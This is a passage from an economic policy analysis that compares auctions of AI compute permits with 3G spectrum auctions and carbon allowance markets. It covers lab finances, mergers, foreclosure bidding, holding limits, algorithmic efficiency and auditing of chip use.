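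AT&T also increased its network spending. Its debt was a bigger worry than Verizon's, but mainly because of the entertainment companies it had bought, which, like France Télécom's acquisitions, had done more damage than licences. It received about $40 billion when it separated its WarnerMedia business in 2022.

This fits the sunk-cost argument well, but it was an easy test because Verizon's business generated around $40 billion in cash a year and interest rates were extremely low. An investor-funded start-up would have found the same bill much harder to finance.

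### What a lab already owes

Anthropic's filings for its November 2026 share sale give an unusually detailed view of a frontier lab's finances. The first public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on 26 October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the commitments in it at up to $750 billion, including chip leases. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), an amendment two weeks later listed $900.9 billion in commitments, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

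The total is uncertain in both directions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total is conditional or comes with a right to terminate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes $150–175 billion of expected compute payments.

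The firmest part is the minimum payments that Anthropic owes three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists these as $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

Its customers have made few promises in return, and Kahn explains that many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. The phone companies similarly had a fixed cost for twenty years and customers who could switch.

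For now Anthropic can pay. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and computing and infrastructure cost it $9.9 billion. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). At the end of September it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, roughly twice what it owed for the following year. Its initial public offering then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

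The phone companies borrowed, whereas Anthropic has raised most of its money from shareholders, who can't demand repayment when business is bad. But a minimum payment to a cloud company works much like a debt, because it stays the same if revenue falls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans around a fairly pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still meet its commitments if demand is lower than expected.

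The phone companies' troubles became serious when share prices fell. AI shares also fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending ("Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", November 2026).

Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day, 19 November, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). One of the strongest labs could therefore still raise a huge sum in a weak market. This is little evidence that a smaller lab could, and in 2002 investors abandoned the smaller companies first.

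### Would permits add to the bill or replace part of it?

A phone company had to pay for its licence as well as its masts, and the licence didn't reduce the number of masts it needed. A compute cap is different because it limits how many chips the labs can run, so they would spend less on chips.

Suppose that without a cap the labs would run Q₀ chips at a cost of c each per year, and that with a cap they run Q₁ and pay r for each permit. Their total spending rises if

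r > c × (Q₀ − Q₁) / Q₁

If chips cost $20,000 each and a cap cuts the number labs buy each year from 2.5 million to 2 million, their annual spending on chips falls from $50 billion to $40 billion. At a permit price of $5,000 per chip, permits cost $10 billion, so total spending stays at $50 billion. At $10,000, permits cost $20 billion, of which $10 billion replaces spending on chips and $10 billion is additional.

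The permit price depends on how badly the labs want the chips they would have to go without. If they can easily manage with fewer, the price will be low and their total spending may even fall, but if they are desperate for more, their spending will rise. Their current contracts suggest that they would be quite desperate.

Those contracts also make the first years of a cap much more expensive. If the labs in the example had already promised to pay for all 2.5 million chips, they would owe the full $50 billion plus $20 billion for permits, and half a million chips would sit idle. Some contracts might let labs avoid paying for capacity they can't use. Anthropic, for example, can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, so it might not have to pay for a data centre that the cap prevented Microsoft from opening. A government could avoid most of the problem by announcing the cap several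 years ahead, or by setting it above existing capacity and slowing growth from there.

Chipmakers would probably bear some of the cost too, because with fewer buyers they would have to lower their prices. A 25% discount on a $40,000 chip that lasts five years would save a lab $2,000 a year, a fifth of the cost of a $10,000 permit. A lab that had already bought its chips, or rented them at a fixed price, would not get the discount.

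The length of the permits would matter at least as much as their price, because only long permits paid for up front would look much like a 3G licence on a balance sheet. If permits added a quarter to the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for the coming year, one-year permits would cost it about $18 billion. Five-year permits at the same annual price would cost about $88 billion up front, more than Anthropic raised in its record share sale.

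A lab can save money next quarter by buying fewer short-term permits, so they are not a sunk cost. Labs would therefore consider the permit price when setting their own prices. But customers would pay more mainly because the cap makes AI scarce, as they would if the permits were free.

The oil companies' behaviour in 1986 suggests a more specific worry. A lab that ran short of money would be reluctant to cut the computing that serves paying customers. Safety research could be among the first things it cut, because that research brings in little revenue in the short term. Large up-front payments could therefore undermine a policy meant to make AI safer, which is a stronger reason to avoid them than any effect on what customers pay.

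## Did spectrum auctions leave fewer competitors?

The five companies that won British 3G licences in 2000 have since combined into three. The United States had six national mobile networks that year and also has three now. A compute auction with similar results could leave a country with only two or three frontier labs. But the auctions may not have caused the decline, because mobile networks have also merged or closed in countries that never auctioned 3G licences.

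The first American auctions increased competition. Until the mid-1990s most cities had two mobile phone companies, because the FCC had given out two licences per market. *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies* (Hazlett and Muñoz, 2009) reports that the next set of licences, which the FCC auctioned, added 120 megahertz of spectrum to the original 50. By 2000 six national networks were competing.

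### Britain, Germany and the United States

Britain had added competitors without an auction. The government gave its first mobile frequencies to two companies in 1985 and most of a second band to two newcomers, Orange and One2One, in 1991. Myers, a former economist at the regulator Ofcom, reports that the newcomers' combined market share rose from under 30% in 1997–98 to just over 50% four years later.

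Three, the entrant that Hutchison backed in the 3G auction, became the fifth operator in 2003. The number returned to four in 2010, when Orange merged with T-Mobile (formerly One2One) to form EE. In 2016 the European Commission stopped Three from buying O2, BT's former mobile business. Clifford Chance's *CMA Clears Vodafone/Three UK Merger* (2024) notes that in all but one recent major merger from four networks to three, the Commission had either blocked the deal or made the companies create a new fourth network.

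Vodafone and Three merged in 2025. Britain had left the European Union by then, so its own Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided the case. According to its *How we investigated the Vodafone / Three merger*, the CMA provisionally expected the merger to lead to higher prices or worse service for tens of millions of customers. It also worried that virtual operators, which sell phone service over other companies' networks, would have three suppliers to bargain with instead of four. The CMA approved the merger after the companies made binding promises to carry out an eight-year network plan and, for three years, to cap some prices and offer virtual operators preset terms. In July 2026 Vodafone bought Hutchison's 49% of the merged company for £4.3 billion (Vodafone, 2026), so Hutchison, which had backed Britain's only 3G entrant, no longer has a stake in a British network.

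Germany's six 3G winners soon fell to four because MobilCom and the Telefónica–Sonera venture never opened 3G networks. Telefónica later returned to Germany by buying O2, and its takeover of E-Plus in 2014 reduced the number to three. The European Commission allowed the takeover on condition that Telefónica sell some of its network capacity to a virtual operator. The buyer, Drillisch, later became part of 1&1, which won frequencies at auction in 2019 and opened its own mobile network in December 2023. That brought the number back to four, although 1&1 started with few masts and relied on another operator's network in most places.

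In 1994, the US FCC limited each company to 45 megahertz of mobile spectrum in any area. It later relaxed this cap, then abolished it at the start of 2003 and began judging each deal separately. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, leaving four national networks. The government stopped AT&T (formerly Cingular) from buying T-Mobile in 2011 but let T-Mobile merge with Sprint in 2020.

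To replace Sprint, the government arranged for DISH, a satellite television company with a lot of unused spectrum, to buy Sprint's prepaid phone business and build a fourth network. DISH's network reached 70% of the population by 2023 but attracted few customers. The FCC questioned whether DISH's parent company, EchoStar, was making enough use of its licences. In August and September 2025, EchoStar agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion. It planned to keep its phone customers but serve them mainly over AT&T's network.

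The end of the American cap probably made some of these mergers easier, since in many cities Cingular and AT&T Wireless together held more spectrum than the cap had allowed. But it can't explain what happened in Europe, where the cap never applied.

### Did the auctions cause the mergers?

A national network needs masts across the whole country even if it has few customers, so much of its cost is fixed. Suppose each company's fixed cost is €2.2 billion a year. Competition lowers prices, so suppose also that the industry's total yearly income before fixed costs is €12 billion with three companies, €10 billion with four and €8 billion with five.

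| Companies | Income per company (€ billion) | Profit per company (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

The market can support four companies but not five. With four, any two earn a combined €0.6 billion but would earn €1.8 billion if they merged. They will therefore want to merge even though neither is in trouble, and only the competition authority can stop them. The table leaves out the licence fee, a sunk cost that matters mainly to companies near their borrowing limit.

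If auctions were the main cause of mergers, countries that held beauty contests should have kept more operators. The table compares the nine Western European auctions of 2000–2001 with five countries that held beauty contests or gave their licences away. It counts every company with its own licences and network, including those that share masts.

| Country | Method | 3G licences awarded | Operators at the end of 2025 |
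|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Auction | 5 | 3 |
| Netherlands | Auction | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | Auction | 6 | 4 |
| Italy | Auction | 5 | 4 |
| Austria | Auction | 6 | 3 |
| Switzerland | Auction | 4 | 3 |
| Belgium | Auction | 3 | 4 |
| Greece | Auction | 3 | 3 |
| Denmark | Auction | 4 | 4 |
| France | Beauty contest | 4 | 4 |
| Spain | Beauty contest | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Sweden | Beauty contest | 4 | 4 |
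| Portugal | Beauty contest | 4 | 4 |
| Finland | Beauty contest | 4 | 3 |

All of these countries have three or four operators. Those that lost the most operators had awarded five or six licences, and only countries that held auctions had awarded that many. Some beauty contest winners also failed, including OniWay in Portugal and Orange in Sweden, which never launched. In Spain, Xfera won the fourth licence but started late, and its owner, MásMóvil, merged with Orange in 2024. The European Commission made the merging companies sell spectrum to Digi, a low-cost company, so Spain has three or four operators, depending on whether Digi counts as one yet.

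This is fairly good evidence that fixed costs matter more than how a government awards licences. *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services* (Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues, 2011) similarly suggests that economies of scale may undo a regulator's attempt to create more competitors. By then, Germany and Austria had each gone from six licensees to four. The comparison is imperfect because the countries that used beauty contests later auctioned other frequencies, and some of those auctions brought in new operators. Portugal, for example, reserved spectrum for newcomers in 2021, and Digi opened there in 2024.

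### How much consumers gain from competition

Britain could have raised more money by selling fewer 3G licences, but phone users would have been worse off. Binmore and Klemperer argue that bidders should not decide the number of licences, because phone users have no say in the auction.

Hazlett and Muñoz used quarterly data from 28 countries between 1999 and 2003 to estimate how the prices mobile customers pay depend on the amount of spectrum in use and on how concentrated the market is. Prices were lower where operators had more spectrum and where competition was stronger.

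They then estimated what would happen in a country like Britain if operators received 140 more megahertz, the amount in the 3G auction. The price of a one-minute call would fall from 27 to 23 cents, and people would talk 18% more. Customers would gain $162 million a month, counting savings on calls they already made and the benefit of extra calls. If this continued forever, it would be worth about $39 billion today at a 5% annual discount rate.

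The British auction raised about $34 billion, but most of that was a transfer from phone companies to the government. The country as a whole gained only because the revenue could replace taxes that discourage work and investment. Hazlett and Muñoz use a common estimate that each dollar of tax does 33 cents of damage to the economy, which makes the auction revenue worth about $11.3 billion to the country. The consumer gain is more than three times as large, and would still be about $19 billion at a discount rate of 10%.

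Britain got both benefits, but Hazlett and Muñoz think Belgium and Greece gave up the larger benefit for the smaller one by leaving a fourth licence unsold at the reserve price. Klemperer had seen no obvious reason to criticise those reserve prices. The table shows each country's estimated losses and gains in millions of dollars.

| | Belgium | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' loss, if a fourth operator would have taken the licence for free | 2,237 | 2,976 |
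| Consumers' loss, if the three incumbents would have shared the spectrum | 1,336 | 1,926 |
| Benefit of the auction revenue | 136 | 145 |

These estimates assume that extra spectrum affects prices in much the same way everywhere, and the data cover only four and a half years. But the losses are roughly ten to twenty times the benefit, so the model could be quite inaccurate without changing the conclusion. The companies put little value on more spectrum. Greece offered the three winners extra frequencies at a tenth of the original reserve price, and one bought none. An operator gains little from extra capacity if it mainly lowers the prices its customers pay.

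Compute permits differ from spectrum licenses because the government wants to limit total compute use. Hazlett and Muñoz count every extra minute of phone calls as a benefit, whereas a country with a compute cap has decided that AI above some level does more harm than good. New phone companies lowered prices partly by carrying more calls. If labs already use every permit, a new lab can't add much to total output, so it would probably lower prices less than a new phone company did. It could still offer a better or safer model, and its presence would make it harder for a large lab to keep prices up by leaving permits idle.

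### Paying to keep a rival out

An established company has another reason to bid high. Suppose it would earn 100 if it had the market to itself and 40 if it had to compete with an entrant, which would earn 30. One licence is for sale, and the entrant can't operate without it.

The entrant will bid up to 30. The incumbent will bid up to 60, because it would lose that much profit if the entrant got the licence. The incumbent therefore wins for slightly more than 30 and keeps a profit of almost 70, even if it never uses the licence. The whole 60 is foreclosure value, which is what a company gains by keeping a right away from a rival.

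Suppose customers would gain 50 from lower prices and better service if the entrant won the licence. The two companies and their customers would then gain 40 + 30 + 50 = 120 in total. If the incumbent wins instead, it gains 100 and customers gain nothing extra, so the country is worse off by 20 even though the licence went to the highest bidder.

A company that already owns several licences has even more to protect. Cramton and colleagues consider an incumbent with M licences, each of which earns p₁ without a rival and p₂ with one. It would pay up to

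(M + 1) × p₁ − M × p₂

for one more licence. If p₁ is 10 and p₂ is 7, an incumbent with one licence would pay up to 13 and an incumbent with four would pay up to 22. An entrant would pay only 7 in either case, so it has little reason to prepare a bid.

Exclusion is harder when there are several incumbents. Suppose three incumbents would each lose 20 if the entrant got in. Together they would lose 60, as before, but none of them would spend 30 alone to save 20. Each would prefer another incumbent to pay. Myers considers this a serious obstacle, but bidders can sometimes overcome it by sharing the cost.

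Before Britain's 4G auction in 2013, Ofcom worried that EE, O2 and Vodafone would shut Three out of the most valuable band. It had 60 megahertz for sale, so EE, O2 and Vodafone could each buy 20 and leave none for Three. They could have done this without discussing it, because equal shares were an obvious division. Ofcom therefore reserved some spectrum for Three or a newcomer, and used the bids to decide which frequencies to reserve. Three won part of the most valuable band.

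It is hard to know how often companies have bought spectrum to exclude a rival, because a company that does so can nearly always say it needs the extra capacity, and may partly mean it.

### Holding limits, reserved licences and discounts

The simplest remedy is to limit how much spectrum one company can hold. Britain allowed each company only one 3G licence, and since 2013 Ofcom has used a limit of about 37% of all mobile spectrum. Myers notes, as a rough benchmark, that in a market of four, a company with 40% has twice the average share of the other three. Ofcom's limit restricted some bids in 2013 but had no direct effect in 2018 or 2021.

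A strict limit can stop a company from making good use of more spectrum. In 2012 Ofcom let EE use some of its existing frequencies for 4G, although its rivals didn't yet have suitable spectrum. EE opened its 4G service ten months before any of them, and Myers thinks this head start may have pushed them to catch up faster. A large share of spectrum also doesn't necessarily bring a large share of customers. In 2016 EE had 42% of the spectrum and O2 had 14%, but each network carried about a third of British subscribers. O2 could serve more people per megahertz with more masts or better equipment.

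Reserving licences for newcomers has had mixed results. Britain's reserved licence produced Three, which remained an independent competitor for 22 years, but it also needed the government to make an incumbent carry its calls for several years in places where Three had no masts. In France, Free got its licence in a contest for newcomers, undercut the incumbents and won nearly a fifth of the market. Canada reserved spectrum in 2008 and gained at least one newcomer in every region, but Telus and Rogers, two of the three large incumbents, later bought two of the new companies. In Austria, no newcomer came forward for the reserved spectrum.

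A government can also give newcomers a discount, called a bidding credit. In the earlier example, the licence is worth 30 to the entrant, and keeping the entrant out is worth 60 to the incumbent. With a 25% discount, the entrant can bid 40 and pay 30, but the incumbent will still outbid it. The incumbent then pays the government 40 instead of 30, and customers still have only one supplier. The entrant wins only if the discount exceeds 50%. A moderate discount can therefore raise revenue without adding a competitor. Cramton and colleagues think American discounts for small businesses had no major effect on competition.

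Discounts also give large companies a reason to bid through small ones. In an FCC auction that ended in January 2015, two small companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won licences with bids totalling $13.3 billion. Both had almost no revenue, so they claimed the 25% discount for very small businesses, which was worth about $3.3 billion. DISH owned 85% of each company and had supplied most of the money.

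That August the FCC ruled that DISH effectively controlled both companies and refused the discount. The companies paid the full price for some of their licences and defaulted on the others. A federal appeals court accepted the FCC's reasoning in 2017 but told the agency to give the companies a chance to change their agreements with DISH. The FCC refused the discount again, and the court upheld that decision in 2022. Most of the licences the FCC sold in June 2026 came from this default, so the spectrum had gone unused for more than eleven years.

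AI start-ups often have large technology companies as investors, so a discount on compute permits would lead to the same dispute. The government could add an investor's revenue to the start-up's when deciding who qualifies, but many genuine start-ups would then lose the discount. A holding limit would need similar ownership rules, but companies wouldn't get a discount by evading them.

### How many labs would be left?

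A phone company with little spectrum can compensate by building more masts, but an AI lab with few permits couldn't legally compensate by running more chips. Better algorithms might make up for some of the shortage, but a lab that fell too far short of the compute a leading model requires could no longer compete at the frontier. Its largest rivals would therefore have a strong motive to outbid it.

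Excluding a lab would still cost a lot in a uniform-price auction. Suppose there are 2 million one-year permits and the price would normally be $10,000. Lab A buys 800,000 of them. A smaller lab wants 200,000 and would pay up to $12,000 each. To take those permits, Lab A has to push the price just above $12,000, and this is what it costs if the other labs still buy as many permits as before:

- Lab A pays $2,000 more for each of the 800,000 permits it would have bought anyway, or $1.6 billion.
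- It pays $12,000 each for 200,000 extra permits. If each is worth only $8,000 to it, it loses another $0.8 billion.

Lab A would therefore exclude the smaller lab only if doing so raised its profit by more than $2.4 billion a year. Google could afford to spend that much, but the other large labs would also benefit from the exclusion, so each might wait for another to act. With one-year permits, Lab A would also have to pay again every year, whereas a twenty-year permit could keep a rival out permanently.

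A 40% holding limit would prevent this, because Lab A already holds 800,000 of the 2 million permits and could not buy more. But a limit that is too tight gives labs no reason to outbid each other. With a 20% limit, seven labs can together bid for up to 140% of the permits, but five labs can bid for at most 100%, so each of the five can get its maximum at the reserve price.

The cap might reduce the number of labs more than the auction does. If a lab needs 400,000 chips to stay at the frontier, a cap of 2 million leaves room for at most five labs. If the requirement doubles under the same cap, there is room for only two. British officials faced a similar choice when they decided how many 3G licences to offer, because larger licences allowed better service and smaller ones allowed more competitors. Binmore and Klemperer say officials feared that if they offered six licences, none would be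 large enough to attract a new entrant.

AI also has strong economies of scale. Growiec and colleagues note that training a leading model is very expensive, but that a lab can run the finished model on as many chips as it can get. They expect a handful of companies to dominate as a result. Labs might therefore merge even if the government gave permits away, as phone companies did in countries with beauty contests. To keep several labs, a government would need to control mergers and the permit transfers that come with them, as well as the auction.

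### Would fewer labs be easier to supervise?

Some people would welcome fewer frontier labs. A regulator with 60 inspectors can send 20 to each of three labs but only 12 to each of five. It is also easier for three labs to agree to slow down than for five, because three labs form only three pairs of rivals that may distrust each other, while five form ten. And with fewer companies close behind, the leader may feel less pressure to skip safety tests.

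These are reasonable arguments, but two labs can race each other as hard as five. A regulator would also find it harder to punish a lab that half the country relied on. Suspending one of five equal labs for breaking the rules would cut AI services by about a fifth, while suspending one of two would cut them by half, and the lab would know the government was reluctant to do it. The regulator would also have fewer companies to compare when a lab said some safeguard was impossible.

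A government that wants fewer frontier labs could openly limit their number and choose them based on safety. An auction that doesn't cap each lab's compute allowance might also leave only two or three labs, but they would be the ones with the most money or the most to gain from excluding others.

A permit sale would also not change who owns the labs. Growiec and colleagues compare permit sales that fund a basic income with universal basic capital, which gives everyone capital holdings that pay income but can't be sold. Both make incomes more equal, but only universal basic capital makes ownership more equal. If labs earn $50 billion a year before paying for permits and the permits cost $20 billion, the public receives $20 billion, while the shareholders keep $30 billion and control of the labs. Growiec and colleagues also expect that if a tax on capital funded a basic income, the owners of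 capital would lobby to make the payments grow more slowly than their profits. Labs could do the same with a dividend from permit sales.

More competition wouldn't solve this, because the same wealthy investors could own most of the shares in seven labs. A government could accept shares as payment for some of the permits and hold those shares for the public. It would then profit directly from the labs' growth, which would give it another reason to loosen the cap.

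## How does a compute allowance differ from a spectrum licence?

Interference limits how many mobile networks can share a city's airwaves, but a national compute allowance would exist only because a government had set one, and the next government could change or abolish it.

### A cap that the next government can change

Spectrum licence holders also face some political risk, because a regulator can make existing licences less valuable by releasing more frequencies. But moving the existing users off a band takes years, and a company whose licence has lost value can still run a network with it. A compute permit could become worthless overnight if the government lifted the limit on compute, because companies would no longer need one.

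In an earlier example, labs would run 2.5 million chips without a cap, and a cap of 2 million made a permit worth $10,000 a year. If the value falls in a straight line as the cap rises, a permit is worth $5,000 a year at a cap of 2.25 million and nothing at 2.5 million. A lab that paid $50,000 for a five-year permit has a permit worth $40,000 after one year. It loses half of that if a new government raises the cap to 2.25 million, and all of it if the government scraps the cap.

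Labs would bid less to allow for this. If they see a 20% chance each year that the cap will disappear, a five-year permit is worth on average

$10,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ≈ $33,600

which is a third less than under a guaranteed cap. A one-year permit would still fetch about $10,000. An allowance that came from an international agreement would be riskier still, because the agreement could collapse for reasons that had nothing to do with domestic politics.

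The price of emission allowances, which are permits to release carbon dioxide, can fall sharply within months. *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), a report by the European Union's financial markets regulator, ESMA, records a 29% fall in the European price, from €90 a tonne in January 2026 to €64 in March. Traders were waiting for a review of the market's rules, though conflict in the Middle East was also pushing up energy prices.

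Eleven eastern US states sell allowances to power stations through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI). On 29 April 2026, RGGI announced that Virginia would rejoin on 1 July, half a year earlier than most traders expected. Virginia's power stations were likely to need more allowances than the state would add to the market. According to Xpansiv's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) Quarterly Market Report* (2026), futures reached $55.65 five days after the announcement, more than double their price at the start of 2025. RGGI then announced that it was monitoring the market, and the price at its 3 June auction was just $35 (RGGI, 2026).

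Long permits have one political advantage. A lab that holds them loses money when the cap rises, so it has a reason to defend the cap, whereas a lab that buys permits every year would prefer a higher one. But long permits make the cap expensive to tighten. If the government had sold all 2 million permits for five years and wanted 200,000 back after the first year, it would have to pay the owners at least $8 billion. RGGI defines its allowances as a "limited authorization to emit", which presumably makes it easier for a state to cut them back without paying.

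### The same chips do more each year

Phone companies gradually learned to carry more traffic on the frequencies they had bought, mostly when a new generation of equipment arrived about once a decade, and regulators welcomed this. Better algorithms and training data similarly let AI developers do more with the same amount of compute, but these gains come much faster and work against the purpose of the cap.

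Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold each year. Its 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. This is what those rates would do to a training run that takes 10²⁷ operations today:

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After three years |
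|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| 10× | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| 50× | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²¹ |

The estimates vary so widely partly because labs often don't publish how much compute they used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a gain of two to six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, suggests the gain might be 60 times a year, based on the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running finished models about threefold a year.

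A fixed compute cap would slow AI progress without stopping it, because efficiency would keep improving. The compute used for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, so effective compute grows about fiftyfold. If physical compute were frozen, effective compute would still grow tenfold a year. Measured in factors of ten, annual growth would fall from 1.7 to 1, or by about 40%. On that estimate, a government that wanted to hold capabilities still would have to cut the allowance by 90% every year, whereas carbon caps fall by a few per cent a year.

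The cap might also slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help large training runs more than small ones. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny run of 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. If runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too.

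However, the paper extrapolates from experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. It would be unwise to count on a cap to slow both.

Another problem with capping only large training runs is the "software overhang" that Lifland (2026) warns of in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Researchers would keep finding improvements that nobody was yet allowed to use, and capabilities could jump when the government permitted a large run. A cap on all compute would also restrict the experiments that produce those improvements.

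Better algorithms could raise or lower a permit's value to a bidder. A chip that produces three times as much AI output earns 50% more if the price of that output halves, but 25% less if the price falls to a quarter. Fast progress also makes it less useful to outbid a rival just to keep that rival out. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute would reach the leader's present level about a year later, provided its algorithms were as good as the leader's.

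The cap might eventually stop working altogether. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the point at which one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows when or whether that will happen, but it could easily happen within the term of a twenty-year permit.

### Charging for chips that labs already own

British phone companies bought their 3G licences before they had 3G networks, whereas AI labs already have huge numbers of chips. If every working chip needed a permit, the government would be charging labs to use their own property. Requiring permits only to build new chips, as in Plan A, avoids this, but established labs would then need no permits for the chips they have, while a newcomer would have to buy one for every chip it adds.

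Permits could cost much more if labs already own their chips when the cap begins. In the example, a chip costs $20,000 a year. Suppose $4,000 of that is electricity and upkeep, and the rest is the chip and its building. Under a cap of 2 million chips, the least profitable chip in use earns $30,000 a year. A lab that hasn't yet bought the chip would pay at most $10,000 for a permit. A lab that already owns it can't recover the $16,000 spent on the chip and its building, so it would pay up to $26,000 rather than leave it idle. If the labs own 2.5 million chips when the cap begins, their permits would cost $52 billion in the first year instead of $20 billion. The price would fall to $10,000 only as old chips wore out.

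Even a slight shortage of permits would raise the price sharply. With 2.5 million permits for 2.5 million chips, nobody needs to outbid anyone and the price stays at the reserve. With slightly fewer permits than chips, the price jumps to about $16,000, because that is what the least profitable chip earns after running costs. This is another reason to start with a cap above the existing stock. Alternatively, the government could grandfather existing chips temporarily by giving each one a free permit that ends after, say, five years.

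How many chips would stand idle depends on what the cap covers. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research, training and customers, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If a cap covered only research and training, Anthropic could probably use many of the freed chips to serve customers. But Anthropic also warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to the new ones.

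Owners might also send idle chips abroad, which no phone company could do with its spectrum. In carbon markets, a similar problem, called leakage, occurs when factories move to countries that don't charge for emissions. The European Commission says that European industry still gets many free allowances for this reason, and that a charge on imports will gradually replace them for cement, steel and a few other products. A country with a compute cap could try to charge for AI services from abroad, but this would be harder than charging for imported cement because data crosses borders much more easily.

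### Checking what a lab is running

A breach of a spectrum licence is easier to detect than a breach of a compute allowance. Anyone with a receiver can hear an unlicensed broadcaster, and the company whose signal it disrupts has reason to complain. A lab that runs more chips than its permits allow causes no such interference to alert others.

Large data centres are still difficult to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that they use a lot of power and that only a few companies make the chips inside them. It is harder to find out what the chips are being used for.

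Dean and Larsen propose a ceiling on research compute that relies on audited reports, which would convert different chips into H100-equivalents and count idle ones separately. Lifland wants labs to start publishing such reports as a first step. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the lab claims and that there are no others. A permit system would need much the same accounts, but if every working chip needed a permit, the auditors would mainly have to count chips.

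Permits also make it profitable to deceive the auditors. At $10,000 a permit, a lab with a million chips saves $600 million a year by hiding 6% of them, which is about the error that Dean and Larsen think good auditing could achieve. If auditors find one hidden chip in four, the fine has to be more than $40,000 a chip to make hiding them unprofitable. Honest labs could also complain that they were paying for permits their rivals had avoided buying.

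### Harm that bids leave out

As the earlier example of Lab A and Lab B showed, a plain auction can favour the lab that imposes more risk on everyone else. Carbon auctions don't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Christoph, who proposes permits modelled on carbon markets, concedes that "Compute is not harm". The same million chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that nobody can control.

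Gan's model of a lab during a period of very fast progress illustrates how much the use of compute could matter. Some of the risk builds up every month that a capable model is in use, and the rest comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the lab makes it. Safety research reduces both. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is assumed to be 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts it to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. The lab's total compute stays the same. These are assumed risks, not measurements, but a cap on total compute would apply equally to the safer lab and the more dangerous one.

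The model is also a reason to doubt that slower progress is automatically safer. If a lab takes longer to reach the same capabilities, the monthly risk adds up over more months, so the delay helps only if safety knowledge grows enough in the meantime. A government that auctioned compute would still need separate safety rules, or something like Christoph's risk multiplier.

### Are emission allowances the closer precedent?

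In most of these respects, compute allowances are more like emission allowances than spectrum licences. A government decides how many to issue, all the units are the same, and the buyers already own the equipment that needs them. Someone also has to check how much each buyer uses.

Carbon auctions are simple and frequent. Under the European Union's rules, each auction has a single round of sealed bids, and all winning bidders pay the same price. If two bids tie, a random draw decides between them, which makes it harder for companies to agree on a price in advance. ESMA counts 213 auctions in 2025, about four a week. They sold 589 million allowances for €43 billion, while companies received another 492 million free. The EU has no fixed minimum price, but it cancels an auction if the resulting price would be far below the current market price.

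RGGI has distributed allowances mainly by auction since it began, and holds four auctions a year in the same format. RGGI's *CO2 Allowance Auctions Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the rules. The reserve price was $2.00 in 2014 and rises by 2.5% a year, to $2.69 now. No bidder may bid for more than 25% of the allowances on sale. Companies must share one 25% limit if one owns more than 20% of the other, or if a third company owns more than 20% of both. Under that rule, Microsoft and OpenAI would have to share a limit if Microsoft owned more than 20% of OpenAI.

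RGGI also changes the supply when prices are extreme. In its own example, an auction of 100,000 allowances would clear at $13.50, above a trigger of $13, so RGGI adds 48,000 allowances from a reserve to bring the price down to $13. The real reserve is only a tenth of the year's basic supply. RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* records that in March 2026 the whole reserve was sold and the price still reached $24.99, above that year's trigger of $18.22. That left no reserve allowances for the June auction.

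Such a reserve would be a strange addition to a cap meant to make AI safer, because it would allow more compute just when labs were keenest to expand. RGGI's opposite rule, which withholds up to a tenth of the basic supply in most of its states when the price is low, makes more sense for such a cap.

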